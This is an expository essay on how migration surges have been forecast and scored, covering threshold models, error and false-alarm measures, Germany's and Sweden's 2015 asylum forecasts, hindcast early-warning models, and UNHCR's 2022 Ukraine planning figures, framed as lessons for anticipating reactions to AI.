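# Forecasting sudden human responses to shocks: the record of migration forecasting and its lessons for AI

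## What a migration forecast predicts and how it is scored

Migration forecasters estimate how many people will move to a country, ask for protection there or cross its border without permission. Interior ministries, statistical offices, aid agencies and academic demographers produce these estimates, and governments use them to budget for housing, staff border posts and asylum offices, and draw up contingency plans. Many kinds of migration change slowly enough for last year's figures to be a fair guide. But those figures are of little use when a war, political collapse or change of rule causes a *surge*, a rise far outside the recent range within weeks or months. Forecasters face a similar problem in predicting how workers, firms and governments will react to the rapid spread of artificial intelligence, with fewer past cases to learn from.

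In *Migration Anticipation and Preparedness*, a recent guide to government practice, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) concedes that the arrival of Syrian refugees in Europe in 2015 and 2016 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 surprised most destination countries, although the warning signs look plain in hindsight. It adds that governments do not publish much of their modelling, often including the models themselves. Outsiders can therefore score only part of what officials predicted.

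### What the figures count

An asylum application is a legal act in which a person asks a state for protection and an official registers the request. The count is fairly exact, but it depends on registration capacity as well as on how many people seek asylum, so applications lag behind arrivals when the registration desks are full.

An irregular crossing is a detected unauthorised crossing of a border. Frontex, the EU border agency, calls this an "illegal border crossing" and can count the same person more than once, for instance if they enter the EU, leave and enter again further along the route. It does not count people who cross undetected, so heavier patrols can raise the figure even when the actual number of crossings, detected or not, stays the same.

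Applications and crossings are *flows*, which count people or events during a period. The number of refugees on record in a country is a *stock*, which counts those present on a given date. A stock can stay high for years after the flow into it has stopped.

Net migration is immigration minus emigration. The United Nations defines a long-term migrant as someone who changes country of usual residence for at least twelve months, so a family that flees a war and goes home after eight months is not counted under that definition. A country with 600,000 arrivals and 400,000 departures has the same net migration as one with 250,000 arrivals and 50,000 departures, but very different needs for housing and staff. *Assessing time series models for forecasting international migration* (Bijak, Disney and colleagues, 2019) calls net migration "an artificial measure" for this reason. It also shows how thin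 the underlying data can be. Britain's main source at the time was a passenger survey, which in 2016 found just over 3,000 people who said they were migrating. The survey recorded how long they intended to stay, which may differ from how long they stayed.

The OECD advises forecasting each category separately. Asylum applications and irregular crossings can shift abruptly, while labour, student and family migration tend to follow steadier patterns. Governments have put most of their effort into forecasting asylum applications. According to the OECD's *Current state of play*, at least 13 member countries regularly forecast them, eight forecast labour migration, and only Sweden and the United States forecast irregular crossings. For crossings, most EU countries rely on a Frontex risk model that does not directly estimate future flows.

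### Forecasts, planning figures, scenarios and early warnings

A *forecast*, in the strict sense, is a dated, checkable statement of how large a future flow will be or how probable an event is. An example is "Between 8,000 and 12,000 people will apply for asylum here from January to June, with 80% probability." A *conditional forecast* adds a condition, such as "if the neighbouring country keeps its border open", and nobody can fairly score it if the border closes.

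Agencies also publish *planning figures*, which they use to budget and prepare. A planning figure need not be the agency's best estimate. An agency may plan for 50,000 arrivals while expecting 30,000, because running out of beds is worse than having spare ones. In that case, comparing the planning figure with actual arrivals doesn't measure how well the agency forecast them. If 30,000 people come, the agency's forecast was correct even though it planned for 20,000 more.

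A *scenario* describes one possible future, usually with no probability attached. Sardoschau (2020) writes in *The Future of Migration to Germany* that scenarios "have no predictive objective" and that experts use them to work out which assumptions are reasonable. Bijak and colleagues point out that one can later measure how far a scenario was from what happened, but without a stated probability, one cannot judge whether its author was overconfident.

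An *early warning* signals that a surge has become more likely, without giving its exact size. Sardoschau distinguishes early-warning systems, which look for shocks over the next few months, from models that look decades ahead, which average shocks out and follow population and economic growth. Long-range projections are not meant to predict a war in a particular year, so missing one does not count as a failure, but they cannot help an official who must find tents that year.

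The OECD judges that migration forecasts can usefully extend 12 to 18 months ahead, even with the right information systems in place. This is an assessment by practitioners, and there is no sharp cut-off, but other evidence also suggests that forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they extend. Bijak and colleagues compared official British assumptions about net migration since 1970 with later estimates and found that the average error grew almost in a straight line with each further year ahead. Sardoschau compared three respected methods for Germany and found that their estimates of net migration in 2040 differed by millions. Forecasting migration is difficult partly because its causes must be forecast too. For example, a model that links migration to unemployment needs next year's unemployment rate to forecast next year's migration.

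The 12 to 18 months is the outer limit of useful prediction in general, not the notice a government will get of a surge. The OECD's two examples of failure are both surges that surprised governments at much shorter range.

A forecast of a surge can be wrong about its onset, size, destination or duration, and these errors cause different problems, so a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" leaves out most of the useful information. Suppose an agency expects 100,000 people to flee a conflict next spring over three months, with 60,000 going to country A and 40,000 to country B. If they come in winter instead, the total may be correct but the shelters may not be ready. If 20,000 go to A and 80,000 to B, the regional forecast is correct but each national forecast is off by 40,000. If people keep arriving at the forecast monthly rate for a full year, the forecast is accurate for the first three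 months, but the budget covers only a quarter of the year's need.

### Why responses jump

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gave a reason to expect that migration does not rise in proportion to its causes. He considered choices between two options where each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others have already chosen each one. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he also listed migration as an application, since people often follow relatives and neighbours who have already left.

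The same example applies to a town of 100 people who are thinking of leaving. One person has a threshold of 0 and will leave alone, another has a threshold of 1 and will leave once one other person has, and so on up to 99. When the first person leaves, the person with threshold 1 follows. Two people have now left, so the person with threshold 2 follows, and this continues until all 100 have left.

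If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still leaves, but nobody else will move after seeing only one departure, so the process stops. The average threshold in the town rises from 49.50 to 49.51, and the number of departures falls from 100 to one.

In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have acted by step t. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

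and movement stops at the first level where F(r) = r. The jump does not depend on the artificial row of thresholds from 0 to 99. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As the spread of the curve widens, the final number of participants creeps up to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of about 12.2, it leaps to nearly 100.

Surveys of people's willingness to leave can mislead a forecaster. Two towns with the same average answer can behave in opposite ways, because the outcome depends on the few people who would leave first.

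The fragility may be partly an artefact of rigid thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, note that people in Granovetter's model always act exactly when their thresholds are met. They reran the model with a little randomness, so that individuals departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. At the critical spread, with rigid thresholds, about a quarter of the simulated groups reached nearly full participation and the others stalled. With the randomness added, every group reached full participation within about 25 steps, because someone always acted early where the process would otherwise have stopped. But in groups with too few willing starters, rigid thresholds reliably produced no cascade, while random early moves sometimes set one off. Randomness can therefore make the outcome easier or harder to forecast, depending on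 the distribution of thresholds, which is very hard to observe before people move.

Both articles use simulated groups, and the model suits people who have time to wait and watch what others do. Families under shellfire may leave regardless of what their neighbours do. In the model's terms, the shelling drops many thresholds to zero at once, so the hard part is forecasting the shelling.

### Scoring a forecast

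The usual test of a model is to hold back the latest observations, run the model on the earlier ones, and compare. The OECD's *How can the model be evaluated?* sets out the common measures. *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the miss, ignoring its direction:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |actual − forecast|

An error of 5,000 is hard to judge without knowing how a trivial method would have done. The simplest baseline is the *no-change baseline*, which forecasts that next month will equal this month, and a model has to beat it to add anything.

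When forecasts give a range, *coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. If a forecaster issues ten ranges, each with a stated probability of 80%, about eight should contain the outcome. If far fewer do, the ranges are too narrow, and people who rely on them will be underprepared. Ranges that are too wide make people hedge needlessly.

The *Brier score* applies to probability forecasts of events. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and the OECD treats a score below that as a sign of skill. This threshold is much too lenient for rare events. If surges occur in 3% of months, a forecaster who always puts the chance at zero scores 0.03 despite missing every surge.

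Mean absolute error has the same weakness, as an invented year of asylum applications shows. The monthly figures, in thousands, are 10, 11, 9, 10, 40, 10, 11, 9, 10, 40, 10, 10, and the month before the series began also had 10. A "steady" model forecasts 10 every month. An "alert" model forecasts 40 in both surge months and in three quiet months (the third, seventh and twelfth), and 10 in the others.

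| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Surges forecast | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 5,333 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Alert model | 7,667 | 2 of 2 | 3 |
| No-change baseline | 10,667 | 0 of 2 | 2 |

The steady model has the lowest error, half that of the baseline, even though it misses every surge. The baseline forecasts each surge a month late, so it is wrong both in the month of the surge and in the month after. Coverage, the share of months that fall inside the forecast range, does not reveal the steady model's failure either. If the model gives a range of 8,000 to 12,000 with a stated probability of 80%, ten of the twelve months (83%) fall inside it. The model then looks well calibrated, even though the two months outside the range are the surges, the only months that mattered.

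Bijak and colleagues tested 198 combinations of model and data on migration to and from Britain. Some models produced fairly small errors where the flow was stable, as with British nationals, but none predicted well through a shock. A low average error over a quiet decade is therefore poor evidence that a system will predict the next surge, and buyers of forecasts should ask for a separate record of errors in surge months.

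### False alarms and the decision to prepare

Forecasters could build a model that warns more readily, but the usefulness of its warnings would depend on the *base rate*, which is how often surges occur across all comparable cases. Suppose surges occur in 30 of 1,000 country-months (one country observed for one month each). A model that catches 80% of the surges and wrongly flags 10% of the other months would flag 24 surges and 97 of the 970 quiet months. Of its 121 warnings, 24 would be right, or about 20%.

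The 10% and the 20% are easy to confuse. A developer can truthfully report that the model raises a false alarm in only one quiet month in ten, even though four in five of the warnings an official receives are false. Quiet months outnumber surges by more than thirty to one, so false alarms in a tenth of them still outnumber the correct warnings.

Is a warning that is wrong four times in five worth acting on? Meteorologists have a simple rule for this. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparation would avert, and p the probability of the event. Preparing costs C whatever happens. Not preparing costs pL on average. So one should prepare when

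p > C / L

If preparing for a surge costs 2 and would avert a loss of 20, it is worthwhile when the chance of a surge is above 2/20, or 10%. That justifies preparing in flagged months, when the chance is 20%, but not in unflagged months, when it is 6 in 879, or under 1%.

Over the 1,000 months, an agency that never prepares loses 30 × 20 = 600, and one that always prepares spends 2,000. An agency that follows the model spends 242 on its 121 preparations and loses 120 on the six surges it misses. The total is 362, about two fifths less than if it never prepared. Yet the model is less accurate than never warning, as measured by the Brier score. If each warning is treated as a forecast of 100% and each silence as 0%, the model scores 0.103, against 0.030 for never warning.

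To apply the rule, an official needs the probability p that a flow will exceed a set level, which a single-number forecast does not give. The OECD's *How should forecasts be presented to policymakers* recommends ranges and suggests showing this probability.

The saving is not robust, though. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the condition under which warnings beat never acting. With H the share of events that the system catches, F the share of non-events that it flags, s the base rate and k the ratio C/L, it is

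H / F > [k / (1 − k)] × [(1 − s) / s]

Here the left side is 8 and the right side about 3.6. If surges occurred in fewer than about 14 of every 1,000 months, a model with the same skill would cost more than doing nothing. The loss averted matters as much. If tents and staff prevented only half of the 20, the share of alarms that must be correct would rise to 20%, and 24 in 121 falls just short of that. Much of the dispute over whether an early-warning system is worth having is about these inputs, which agencies can seldom state precisely.

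The simple rule also omits the possibility that people may stop heeding warnings after false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004) modified the calculation so that users comply less as false alarms accumulate, and found that the best threshold for a warning can then be above C/L. Stephenson's results instead favour accepting more false alarms when avoiding one ruinous year matters more than keeping the average loss low. In an example with a base rate of one in 30 and a cost-loss ratio of one in ten, the average loss is lowest when the system flags about 8% of non-events, but the loss in a very bad run is lowest at about 23%. The calculation assumes that events are independent, and Stephenson notes that dependence would generally make total losses more variable. Surges that reach several neighbouring countries in the same month are dependent, which strengthens the case for tolerating false alarms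 when one agency must pay for all the surges.

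## Syrian refugees in Europe, 2013–2016

Syria's civil war grew out of the protests of 2011, and most of those who fled went first to Turkey, Lebanon or Jordan. In the second half of 2015, hundreds of thousands of Syrians, along with many Afghans and Iraqis, travelled on through Greece and the Balkans to northern Europe. Germany and Sweden were two of their main destinations. Agencies in both countries revised their forecasts several times during 2015, so we can compare what officials expected with what happened.

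### The German forecasts and Germany's two counts

Germany counted asylum seekers at two stages. When people first asked for protection, officials entered them in a system called EASY, which distributed them among the sixteen federal states. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) later took their formal applications. EASY held no personal data, so it could count the same person more than once.

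CCME's *Allemagne 230 000 demandes d'asile attendues en 2015* (2014) reported that the Federal Office's president, Manfred Schmidt, thought 230,000 asylum applications were possible in the coming year. In February 2015 the Office raised its forecast to 300,000. But DW's *Germany* (2015) reported that 85,400 people applied in the first quarter, double the number a year earlier. On 7 May the Office raised the forecast again, to 400,000 first applications and 50,000 repeat ones. In an answer to parliament, printed as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das dritte Quartal 2015* (2015), the government later attributed this increase to unexpected migration from the Western Balkans, heavier use of the Mediterranean routes and Germany's continuing appeal. On 19 August the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, announced that up to 800,000 people would come. Reuters'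 *Germany expects refugee numbers to reach 800,000 this year* (2015) quotes him as saying this was double the spring forecast.

| Forecast for 2015 | What it counted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2014: 230,000 | Applications | 476,649 | 52% too low |
| Germany, February: 300,000 | Applications | 476,649 | 37% too low |
| Germany, May: 450,000 | Applications | 476,649 | 6% too low |
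| Germany, August: up to 800,000 | EASY registrations | 1,091,894 | 27% too low |
| Sweden, July: 74,000 | Applications | 163,000 | 55% too low |
| Sweden, October: 140,000–190,000 | Applications | 163,000 | Inside the range |

The German outcomes come from BIBB's *Meldungen im EASY-System 2015 und Asylanträge für 2014 und 2015* (2016). The May forecast was the best German forecast by the usual scoring. It was nearly right because the Federal Office could not take applications as fast as people arrived. Opposition members of parliament cited a Syrian whose appointment to apply was almost eight months after he had first reported to the authorities. He needed housing throughout that wait, but the forecast of applications did not include him.

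Much of the increase in the August forecast came from a change in what the Interior Ministry counted. It had decided to forecast the need for housing from registrations alone. By the end of September, EASY had recorded 577,307 registrations against 303,443 applications, or 1.9 for each application. At that ratio, the 450,000 applications forecast in May would correspond to about 855,000 registrations. So the ministry could have doubled its forecast without expecting many more people than it had in May.

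The Office could also have switched to registrations earlier. The monthly gap between the two counts had reached 11,500 people by September 2014. In March 2015 the interior minister of Schleswig-Holstein, one of the states that had to find the housing, expected 500,000 to 550,000 asylum seekers. The federal government told parliament that a newspaper report of this estimate had given it no reason to change the forecast, and that the Office had taken registrations into account since summer 2014. Hohlfeld (2015), in *Vermerk*, a memo for the opposition Left party, found the second claim hard to believe, because relying on registrations had almost doubled the forecast. Members of parliament asked whether the government had kept the forecast low to avoid paying the states more. The government denied that money played any part, but its answer doesn't settle whether it did.

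The application figures were also a poor guide to who was coming. In the first half of 2015, 43% of applicants came from the Western Balkans and only 19% from Syria. Over the whole year, Syrians accounted for 428,468 registrations but only 162,510 applications. An analyst who extrapolated from the spring applications would have expected a largely different group of people from those who arrived in autumn.

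Registrations, by contrast, overstated the number of people. About one registered person in ten never reached the assigned reception centre. In January 2016 the head of the Federal Office estimated that perhaps 300,000 people had registered but not yet applied (BIAJ, 2016), but registrations for 2015 exceeded applications by 615,000. The Interior Ministry later put the true number of arrivals at about 890,000. The August forecast was only about 10% below that figure.

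In October, according to OODA Loop (2015), the newspaper Bild cited a classified government forecast that was much higher, at up to 1.5 million. The number may have been a planning figure.

### Sweden's two forecasts

Sweden's Migration Agency made the larger mistake. In July 2015 it forecast 74,000 asylum applications for the year, fewer than the roughly 80,000 it received in 2014, and in October it raised the forecast to between 140,000 and 190,000, as The Local (2015) reported. In total, 163,000 people applied, and 100,000 of them came within a few autumn months, according to Migrationsverket's *Ten years since 2015* (2025). The agency had some grounds for its low July forecast, because Sweden's share of Europe's asylum seekers had fallen in the first half of the year.

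The outcome fell near the midpoint of the October forecast's range. But more than 100,000 people had already applied by then, so Migrationsverket was forecasting only the last ten weeks of the year. Even for those weeks, its highest figure implied more than twice as many new applicants as its lowest. According to the agency's timeline, the conditions for forecasting had "changed radically" since the previous forecast. Ten days before the October forecast, the agency had revised its emergency plan to receive up to 16,000 asylum seekers a week, whereas its July forecast had implied an average of about 1,400.

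### The signals and what they left open

The plainest of several warnings before 2015 was the number of refugees in the countries bordering Syria. *Asyl- und Flüchtlingsmigration in die EU und nach Deutschland* (2015) reports that in mid-2014 there were 1.1 million refugees in Lebanon, 824,000 in Turkey and 737,000 in Jordan, most of them Syrians. These roughly 2.7 million people were a few days' journey from the EU if they could pay for it. But their number did not determine how many would go. Each additional 1% meant about 27,000 more people travelling, and nobody could forecast the share who would leave to within a few percentage points. In Granovetter's terms, officials could count the refugees but could not observe their thresholds for leaving.

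Aid was also running short. In April 2013, the UN refugee agency warned that more than 400,000 Syrians in Lebanon could lose food assistance within a month, according to Tjaden and Heidland (2024) in *Did Merkel's 2015 decision attract more migration to Germany?*. Doctors Without Borders had reported cuts in medical support there in 2012. Both were good reasons to expect people to move on eventually, but an official who had prepared shelters in Germany because of these warnings would have waited more than two years for the surge.

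Internet searches were an equally imprecise guide to when people would move. Searches in Syria for the Arabic word for "goodbye" peaked in October 2012, three years before the largest movement, while Arabic searches for "Greece" in Turkey peaked in August 2015, after the surge had begun.

Crossings from Turkey to Greece were the most direct signal, since the people counted were already moving. They rose well before the autumn of 2015, but they could not show where people would end up applying for asylum. Someone landing on a Greek island might go on to Germany, Sweden or somewhere else, depending on relatives, money and which borders were open that week. In October, Merjem Maslo, an analyst at the Swedish agency, said that the actions of the EU and its member states would be decisive for future numbers (The Guardian Nigeria, *Sweden expects up to 190,000 asylum seekers this year*, 2015).

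### Did the announcements move people?

In September 2013 Sweden's Migration Agency began giving permanent residence to Syrians who received protection, many of whom had until then received temporary permits. This gave Sweden an advantage over other destinations and may well have led some Syrians to choose it, but it cannot explain the timing of the surge. The offer had been open for nearly two years when Sweden's share of Europe's asylum seekers fell in early 2015, and it was unchanged when 100,000 people came that autumn.

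In late August 2015, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees stopped applying the Dublin Regulation to Syrians. Under these EU rules, the country where asylum seekers first enter the Union is often responsible for their claims, and other countries may send them back there. On 5 September, Chancellor Angela Merkel allowed thousands of people travelling through Hungary to enter Germany. The August decision changed less in practice than it seemed to, because Germany seldom sent people back under the rules. In 2014 it made 35,115 requests to other countries and carried out 4,772 transfers. If the decision drew people, it did so mainly by signalling that they were welcome.

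Critics believed that Merkel's welcome drew migrants to Germany. The economist Paul Collier blamed her for "inviting" them, and her own finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, imagined people abroad asking why they should stay at home when Germany was so welcoming. Tjaden and Heidland tested this claim with four kinds of data from 2000 to 2020: migration flows, asylum applications, surveys of people's wish to migrate, and Google searches.

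Tjaden and Heidland first compared asylum applications from countries that Germany treats as safe with applications from all other countries. Relative to the safe countries, applications from the others had roughly doubled by March 2013, two and a half years before Merkel's decision in September 2015. They then compared Germany with 32 other European destinations, using applicants from the same 155 countries of origin. Germany had begun to pull ahead 25 to 30 months before the decision. Its lead grew for a time afterward and then returned to its 2014–2015 average. Tjaden and Heidland attribute much of the temporary increase in 2016 to people who had arrived in 2015 and were still waiting to apply.

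In the Gallup World Poll, people interviewed in the 30 days after the announcement were no more likely to want to move to Germany than people interviewed in the same country in the 30 days before. Searches for "Germany" did jump in September 2015 and stayed somewhat higher until March 2016, but many of those searchers may only have been following the news. Tjaden and Heidland conclude that the decision came at the peak of an existing trend and had "at best, a transitory effect".

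The order of events supports them. De Maizière announced the forecast of 800,000, four times the previous year's total, before the Dublin decision and more than two weeks before Merkel's decision. Every earlier forecast that year had also been too low, so the excess over 800,000 is weak evidence that the welcome attracted extra people.

However, the study is much better at ruling out a lasting effect than a brief one, and a brief one is what mattered to the people looking for beds. About 515,000 of the year's registrations fell in October, November and December. The comparison between countries cannot show whether some of those people came because of the welcome, because applications lagged arrivals by months and there are no comparable monthly figures for arrivals across Europe. Germany was already diverging from its neighbours before September, which is evidence of an earlier cause but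 also makes any extra push that month hard to isolate. The poll covers the whole world, so it could easily miss a strong reaction among Syrians already in Turkey, who could set out within days.

Germany's welcome did not last. Within months, as Tjaden and Heidland point out, the country had limited family reunification and was backing tighter borders. The fall in numbers after 2015 therefore cannot show how a lasting welcome would have affected migration. The evidence weighs heavily against the idea that Merkel started the movement or made Germany permanently more attractive, but her decision may have led some people to leave sooner or to choose Germany over another country. Nobody has a good estimate of that effect, and a national forecaster needs one because it would change when people arrive and in which country.

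Sweden reversed its asylum policy in November 2015. It introduced border controls, and on 24 November the government announced that it would issue temporary permits and generally reduce its asylum rules to the EU minimum. Identity checks on travellers from Denmark followed in January. A month before the announcement, the Migration Agency had forecast 100,000 to 170,000 asylum seekers for 2016. About 29,000 came, roughly 71,000 below the low end of the forecast. The forecast had assumed that Europe would keep admitting people, but governments stopped doing so, partly because of numbers like those forecast.

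In the EU–Turkey statement of 18 March 2016, Turkey agreed to take back people who crossed irregularly to the Greek islands from 20 March onwards. For each Syrian whom Greece returned, EU countries would resettle another Syrian from Turkey, up to a limit. The EU also promised up to €6 billion for refugees in Turkey. Futák-Campbell and Pütz, in *From the 'Open door' policy to the EU-Turkey deal*, write that the agreement was meant to significantly reduce the number of refugees reaching Europe.

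By the UN refugee agency's count, more than 200,000 people reached Greece by sea in October 2015 and fewer than 4,000 in April 2016. Arrivals had already fallen below 60,000 in February, before the EU–Turkey statement of March 2016. Winter weather explains part of that earlier fall, and states along the Balkan route were also closing their borders. The further drop in April is consistent with the statement having an effect, but the statement and the border closures came within days of each other, so monthly totals are not enough to separate their effects. A forecaster in late 2015 would have had to predict both, and they came out of negotiations that were still going on.

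### Could a model have given the alarm?

Two groups of researchers have since run early-warning models on the data of these years, an exercise known as hindcasting. Napierała, Hilton and colleagues, in *Toward an early warning system for monitoring asylum-related migration flows in Europe*, borrowed a method that factories use to notice when a production line starts to drift. It looks for a change point, a date at which the usual level of a series shifts, by keeping a running total V of unusually high months:

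V(n) = max(V(n−1) + x(n) − μ − k, 0)

Here x(n) is the latest count, μ the usual level and k an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when V passes a limit h. Napierała and colleagues set k at 1 and h at 2.5, both in standard deviations. If three months in a row are two standard deviations above the usual level, each adds 1 to V, and the third sets off the alarm. A single month 3.6 standard deviations above the usual level sets it off immediately.

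To estimate false alarms, they simulated a million series in which nothing changed. Half of these ran for at least 498 observations, about 41 years of monthly data, before a false alarm. An agency watching 150 nationalities at once would still get two or three false alarms a year. Real asylum data would probably produce more, because one high month tends to follow another and the simulated months were independent.

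With the real data, the method gave an alarm for Syrians in February 2014 from asylum applications and in May 2014 from irregular crossings, 19 and 16 months before September 2015. Calling these intervals lead times would overstate how much warning the method gave. Monitoring began in January 2014, when Syrian applications were already rising, so the February alarm detected an increase that was under way. It did not indicate that a far larger increase would follow in autumn 2015.

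The alarm dates also depended heavily on the data. For Greece, the model produced an alarm in January 2015 from monthly applications and a few months earlier from crossings. With weekly applications, the first alarm came in February 2016, after the peak, because that series began only in the autumn of 2015 and the crisis level became the model's baseline. Raising the alarm limit from one standard deviation to two reduced the number of alarms on one Italian series from nine to four. Napierała and colleagues leave it to the user to judge which alarms are true, so there is no count of surges caught and missed.

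Barker and Bijak (2023), in *Could we have seen it coming?*, do provide a tally. They tried to predict, six months ahead, whether a month would count as a crisis in Syrian applications to the EU and several neighbouring countries. A crisis month needed more than 300 applications, a level well above that of the previous year, and rapid growth. Their predictors included Google searches in Arabic, a database of news reports on protests and fighting, and American trade with Syria. A statistical procedure called LASSO chose among the many candidates and time lags by dropping those that added little. They tested three definitions of rapid growth:

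| Growth required for a crisis month | Crisis months caught | Missed | False alarms | Quiet months without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% in 12 months, plus an earlier rate over 100% | 55 | 6 | 2 | 91 |
| Over 50% in 12 months, plus an earlier rate over 50% | 64 | 0 | 5 | 86 |
| Over 50% in 6 months, plus an earlier rate over 50% | 30 | 4 | 11 | 110 |

The second model identified all 64 crisis months, with an accuracy of 97%. Those months represent far fewer than 64 separate surges, because most belong to one episode that began in 2011. The model signalled a crisis almost continuously from August 2011 until late 2015, so an official could not have used it to tell that autumn 2015 would be different from the previous four years.

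Barker and Bijak compare their models with a coin toss, which is easy to beat here. If the 64 crisis months had formed one unbroken run, a baseline that predicted no change over six months would have missed the first six and given six false alarms after the last. It would have been right in 143 of the 155 months, or 92%. The real crisis months were more scattered, so the baseline would do somewhat worse, but persistence probably explains most of the 97%.

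Knowing the outcome helped Napierała and colleagues moderately. To their credit, they set the alarm's sensitivity by simulation rather than by fitting it to 2015. But they chose Syrians, Afghans, Iraqis and Nigerians because these groups later made up about 60% of applications, and they knew which years to treat as normal.

Barker and Bijak relied on hindsight much more. They used LASSO to pick predictors from data that included the crisis, and they set the alarm cut-off at the value that worked best over the same months. They also tightened the definition of a crisis after looking at the Syrian figures. They concede that "with hindsight, it is always easy" to find clear signals. An analyst in 2010 would probably not have chosen to monitor searches for the Arabic words for "goodbye" and "reunification". A fairer test would hold back 2015 and choose the search terms, lags and cut-offs from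 earlier data alone. When they applied the same procedure to Ukraine, it selected a largely different set of predictors, so an agency relying on the Syrian signals would have been watching many of the wrong ones.

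## Ukraine, 2022

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within ten days more than 1.5 million people had fled to neighbouring countries. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, published three planning figures during the year: about 4 million refugees in March, 8.3 million in April and 9.65 million in October. It later estimated that about 5.7 million refugees were in Europe at the end of the year. The March figure was too low. The gap between the April figure and the year-end estimate does not measure a forecasting error, because the two count different things.

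### The first planning figure

The 4 million appears in UNHCR's *Ukraine Situation Supplementary Appeal 2022* (2022), an early March request to donors. UNHCR estimated that "over 4 million" people might flee within six months of the invasion. In a chart of planning figures, it called 4 million a "projected scenario", and it budgeted to help 2.4 million of them. After the number of refugees passed 4 million, UNHCR (2022) wrote in a revised appeal that the emergency had exceeded "the worst-case scenario". The agency had used roughly the same number as a minimum, a scenario and a maximum, and never gave it a probability.

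The appeal's figure of 4 million people over six months already looked too low when it was published. It implied about 22,000 arrivals a day, while the average for the first ten days was 150,000. For the total to stay at 4 million, arrivals would have had to drop at once to under 15,000 a day, a tenth of the early rate. UNHCR had good reason to expect some slowdown, since those who can leave most easily tend to go first. But counts published on 18 March (UNHCR, 2022) and 6 April (UNHCR, 2022) show that about 55,000 people a day were still leaving between those dates.

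*Ukraine refugee total exceeds worst-case U.N. estimate* (Hatoum and Keaten, 2022) reported that the total passed 4 million on 30 March, after five weeks. That total came from governments' counts of people entering, so anyone who had left Ukraine, returned and left again could be counted twice. The UN's worst-case estimate was too low even without these repeats. In June UNHCR began publishing an estimate of individuals, and by 7 June it had found at least 4.8 million across Europe, with eleven weeks of the six-month forecast period remaining.

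UNHCR also commissioned an outside evaluation. In *Evaluation of UNHCR's Level 3 Regional Refugee Emergency Response*, Juillard, Charlot and colleagues (2023) report that the number of refugees reached seven million on 30 August. That would make the March figure 43% too low. UNHCR later cut its year-end count by about a quarter. If the August count was too high by the same proportion, the true number was about 5.1 million, and the March figure was still 22% too low.

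### Crossings, returns and people

A woman might leave Kharkiv in March, go home in May to check on her flat, leave again in June and return for good in November. Border guards would record two crossings out and two back, but she would count as one refugee in the summer and as none at the end of the year.

Martial law barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving Ukraine, so about 78% of refugee households were separated from relatives. By October almost a quarter of the refugees had been back at least once, according to Juillard and colleagues. The International Organization for Migration's *Ukraine response* page reports 17.4 million crossings out of Ukraine and 9.4 million back by 10 January 2023.

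UNHCR announced its projection of 8.3 million refugees from Ukraine on 26 April, as Malay Mail's *UN expecting 8.3 million refugees from Ukraine this year* (2022) reported. UNHCR's *Ukraine Regional Refugee Response Plan and Flash Appeal* (2022) defines the figure as total projected entries by December, made up of 4.2 million people who would stay in the region around Ukraine and 4.1 million who would travel on. The total includes citizens of other countries who had been living in Ukraine.

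The projection of 8.3 million should be compared with the number of different people who left Ukraine at any point before the end of December, but neither border crossings nor the year-end refugee count measures this. The projection is less than half the number of crossings out of Ukraine, but crossings count some people several times. It is 46% higher than the 5.7 million refugees and asylum-seekers in UNHCR's *Ukraine situation*, which leaves out everyone who fled and then went home to stay. For the projection to be correct, about 2.6 million people would have had to leave and then either return for good or move on outside Europe. That is quite possible, given the 9.4 million crossings back. Subtracting returns from exits even suggests that 8.0 million people were still abroad, although any uncounted return would make that number too high.

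UNHCR's figure for the stock at the end of December also changed, from 7.8 million in its *Europe Monthly Update* (2022) to 5.7 million on the later page, which gives no reason for the difference. UNHCR (2025) warns that its figures are estimates and that it may amend them retroactively. The April projection was 6% too high against the first figure and 46% too high against the later one.

One part of the April plan can be compared directly with later figures. UNHCR's *Ukraine Situation Regional Refugee Response Plan* (2022) projected how many people would still be in each country in December (a stock). UNHCR's *Ukraine Situation Flash Update #38* (2023) gives the numbers for January.

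| Country | Projected to remain, December 2022 | Counted, January 2023 | Projection divided by count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 2,600,000 | 1,563,386 | 1.7 |
| Romania | 350,000 | 103,825 | 3.4 |
| Moldova | 250,000 | 102,016 | 2.5 |
| Hungary | 250,000 | 33,446 | 7.5 |
| Slovakia | 200,000 | 105,533 | 1.9 |
| Total | 3,650,000 | 1,908,206 | 1.9 |

The counts are registrations for temporary protection, except in Moldova, where UNHCR estimated how many people had stayed. Registrations miss some people, most of all in Hungary, where Juillard and colleagues note that far more refugees remained than had registered. But leaving Hungary out lowers the overall ratio only to 1.8. UNHCR clearly overestimated how many people would stay in the countries bordering Ukraine, but its total may have been about right.

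In October UNHCR raised its planning figure again, to "up to 9.65 million" (*Ukraine Situation*). Attacks had cut power and heating in many areas, and winter was coming. By mid-January the neighbouring countries had reported no significant increase in arrivals. The figure was therefore a poor forecast, but it could still have been a sensible number to prepare for.

### Predicting the war and predicting the flight

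UNHCR published the 4 million figure after the war had begun, so none of the underestimate came from failing to foresee the war.

Before 24 February a forecaster had to estimate both whether Russia would launch a full-scale invasion and how many people would flee if it did. American officials had warned publicly of an attack for weeks, but the invasion still shocked many scholars of the region, international observers and policymakers, according to Calvo, Lin and colleagues in *#DataForUkraine*. UNHCR's staffing suggests that it had not prepared for a mass exodus. Its office in Hungary had fewer than 20 staff and also covered Moldova and Slovakia, where it had none. The agency may have taken the risk of war seriously but lacked the money to post people there in advance.

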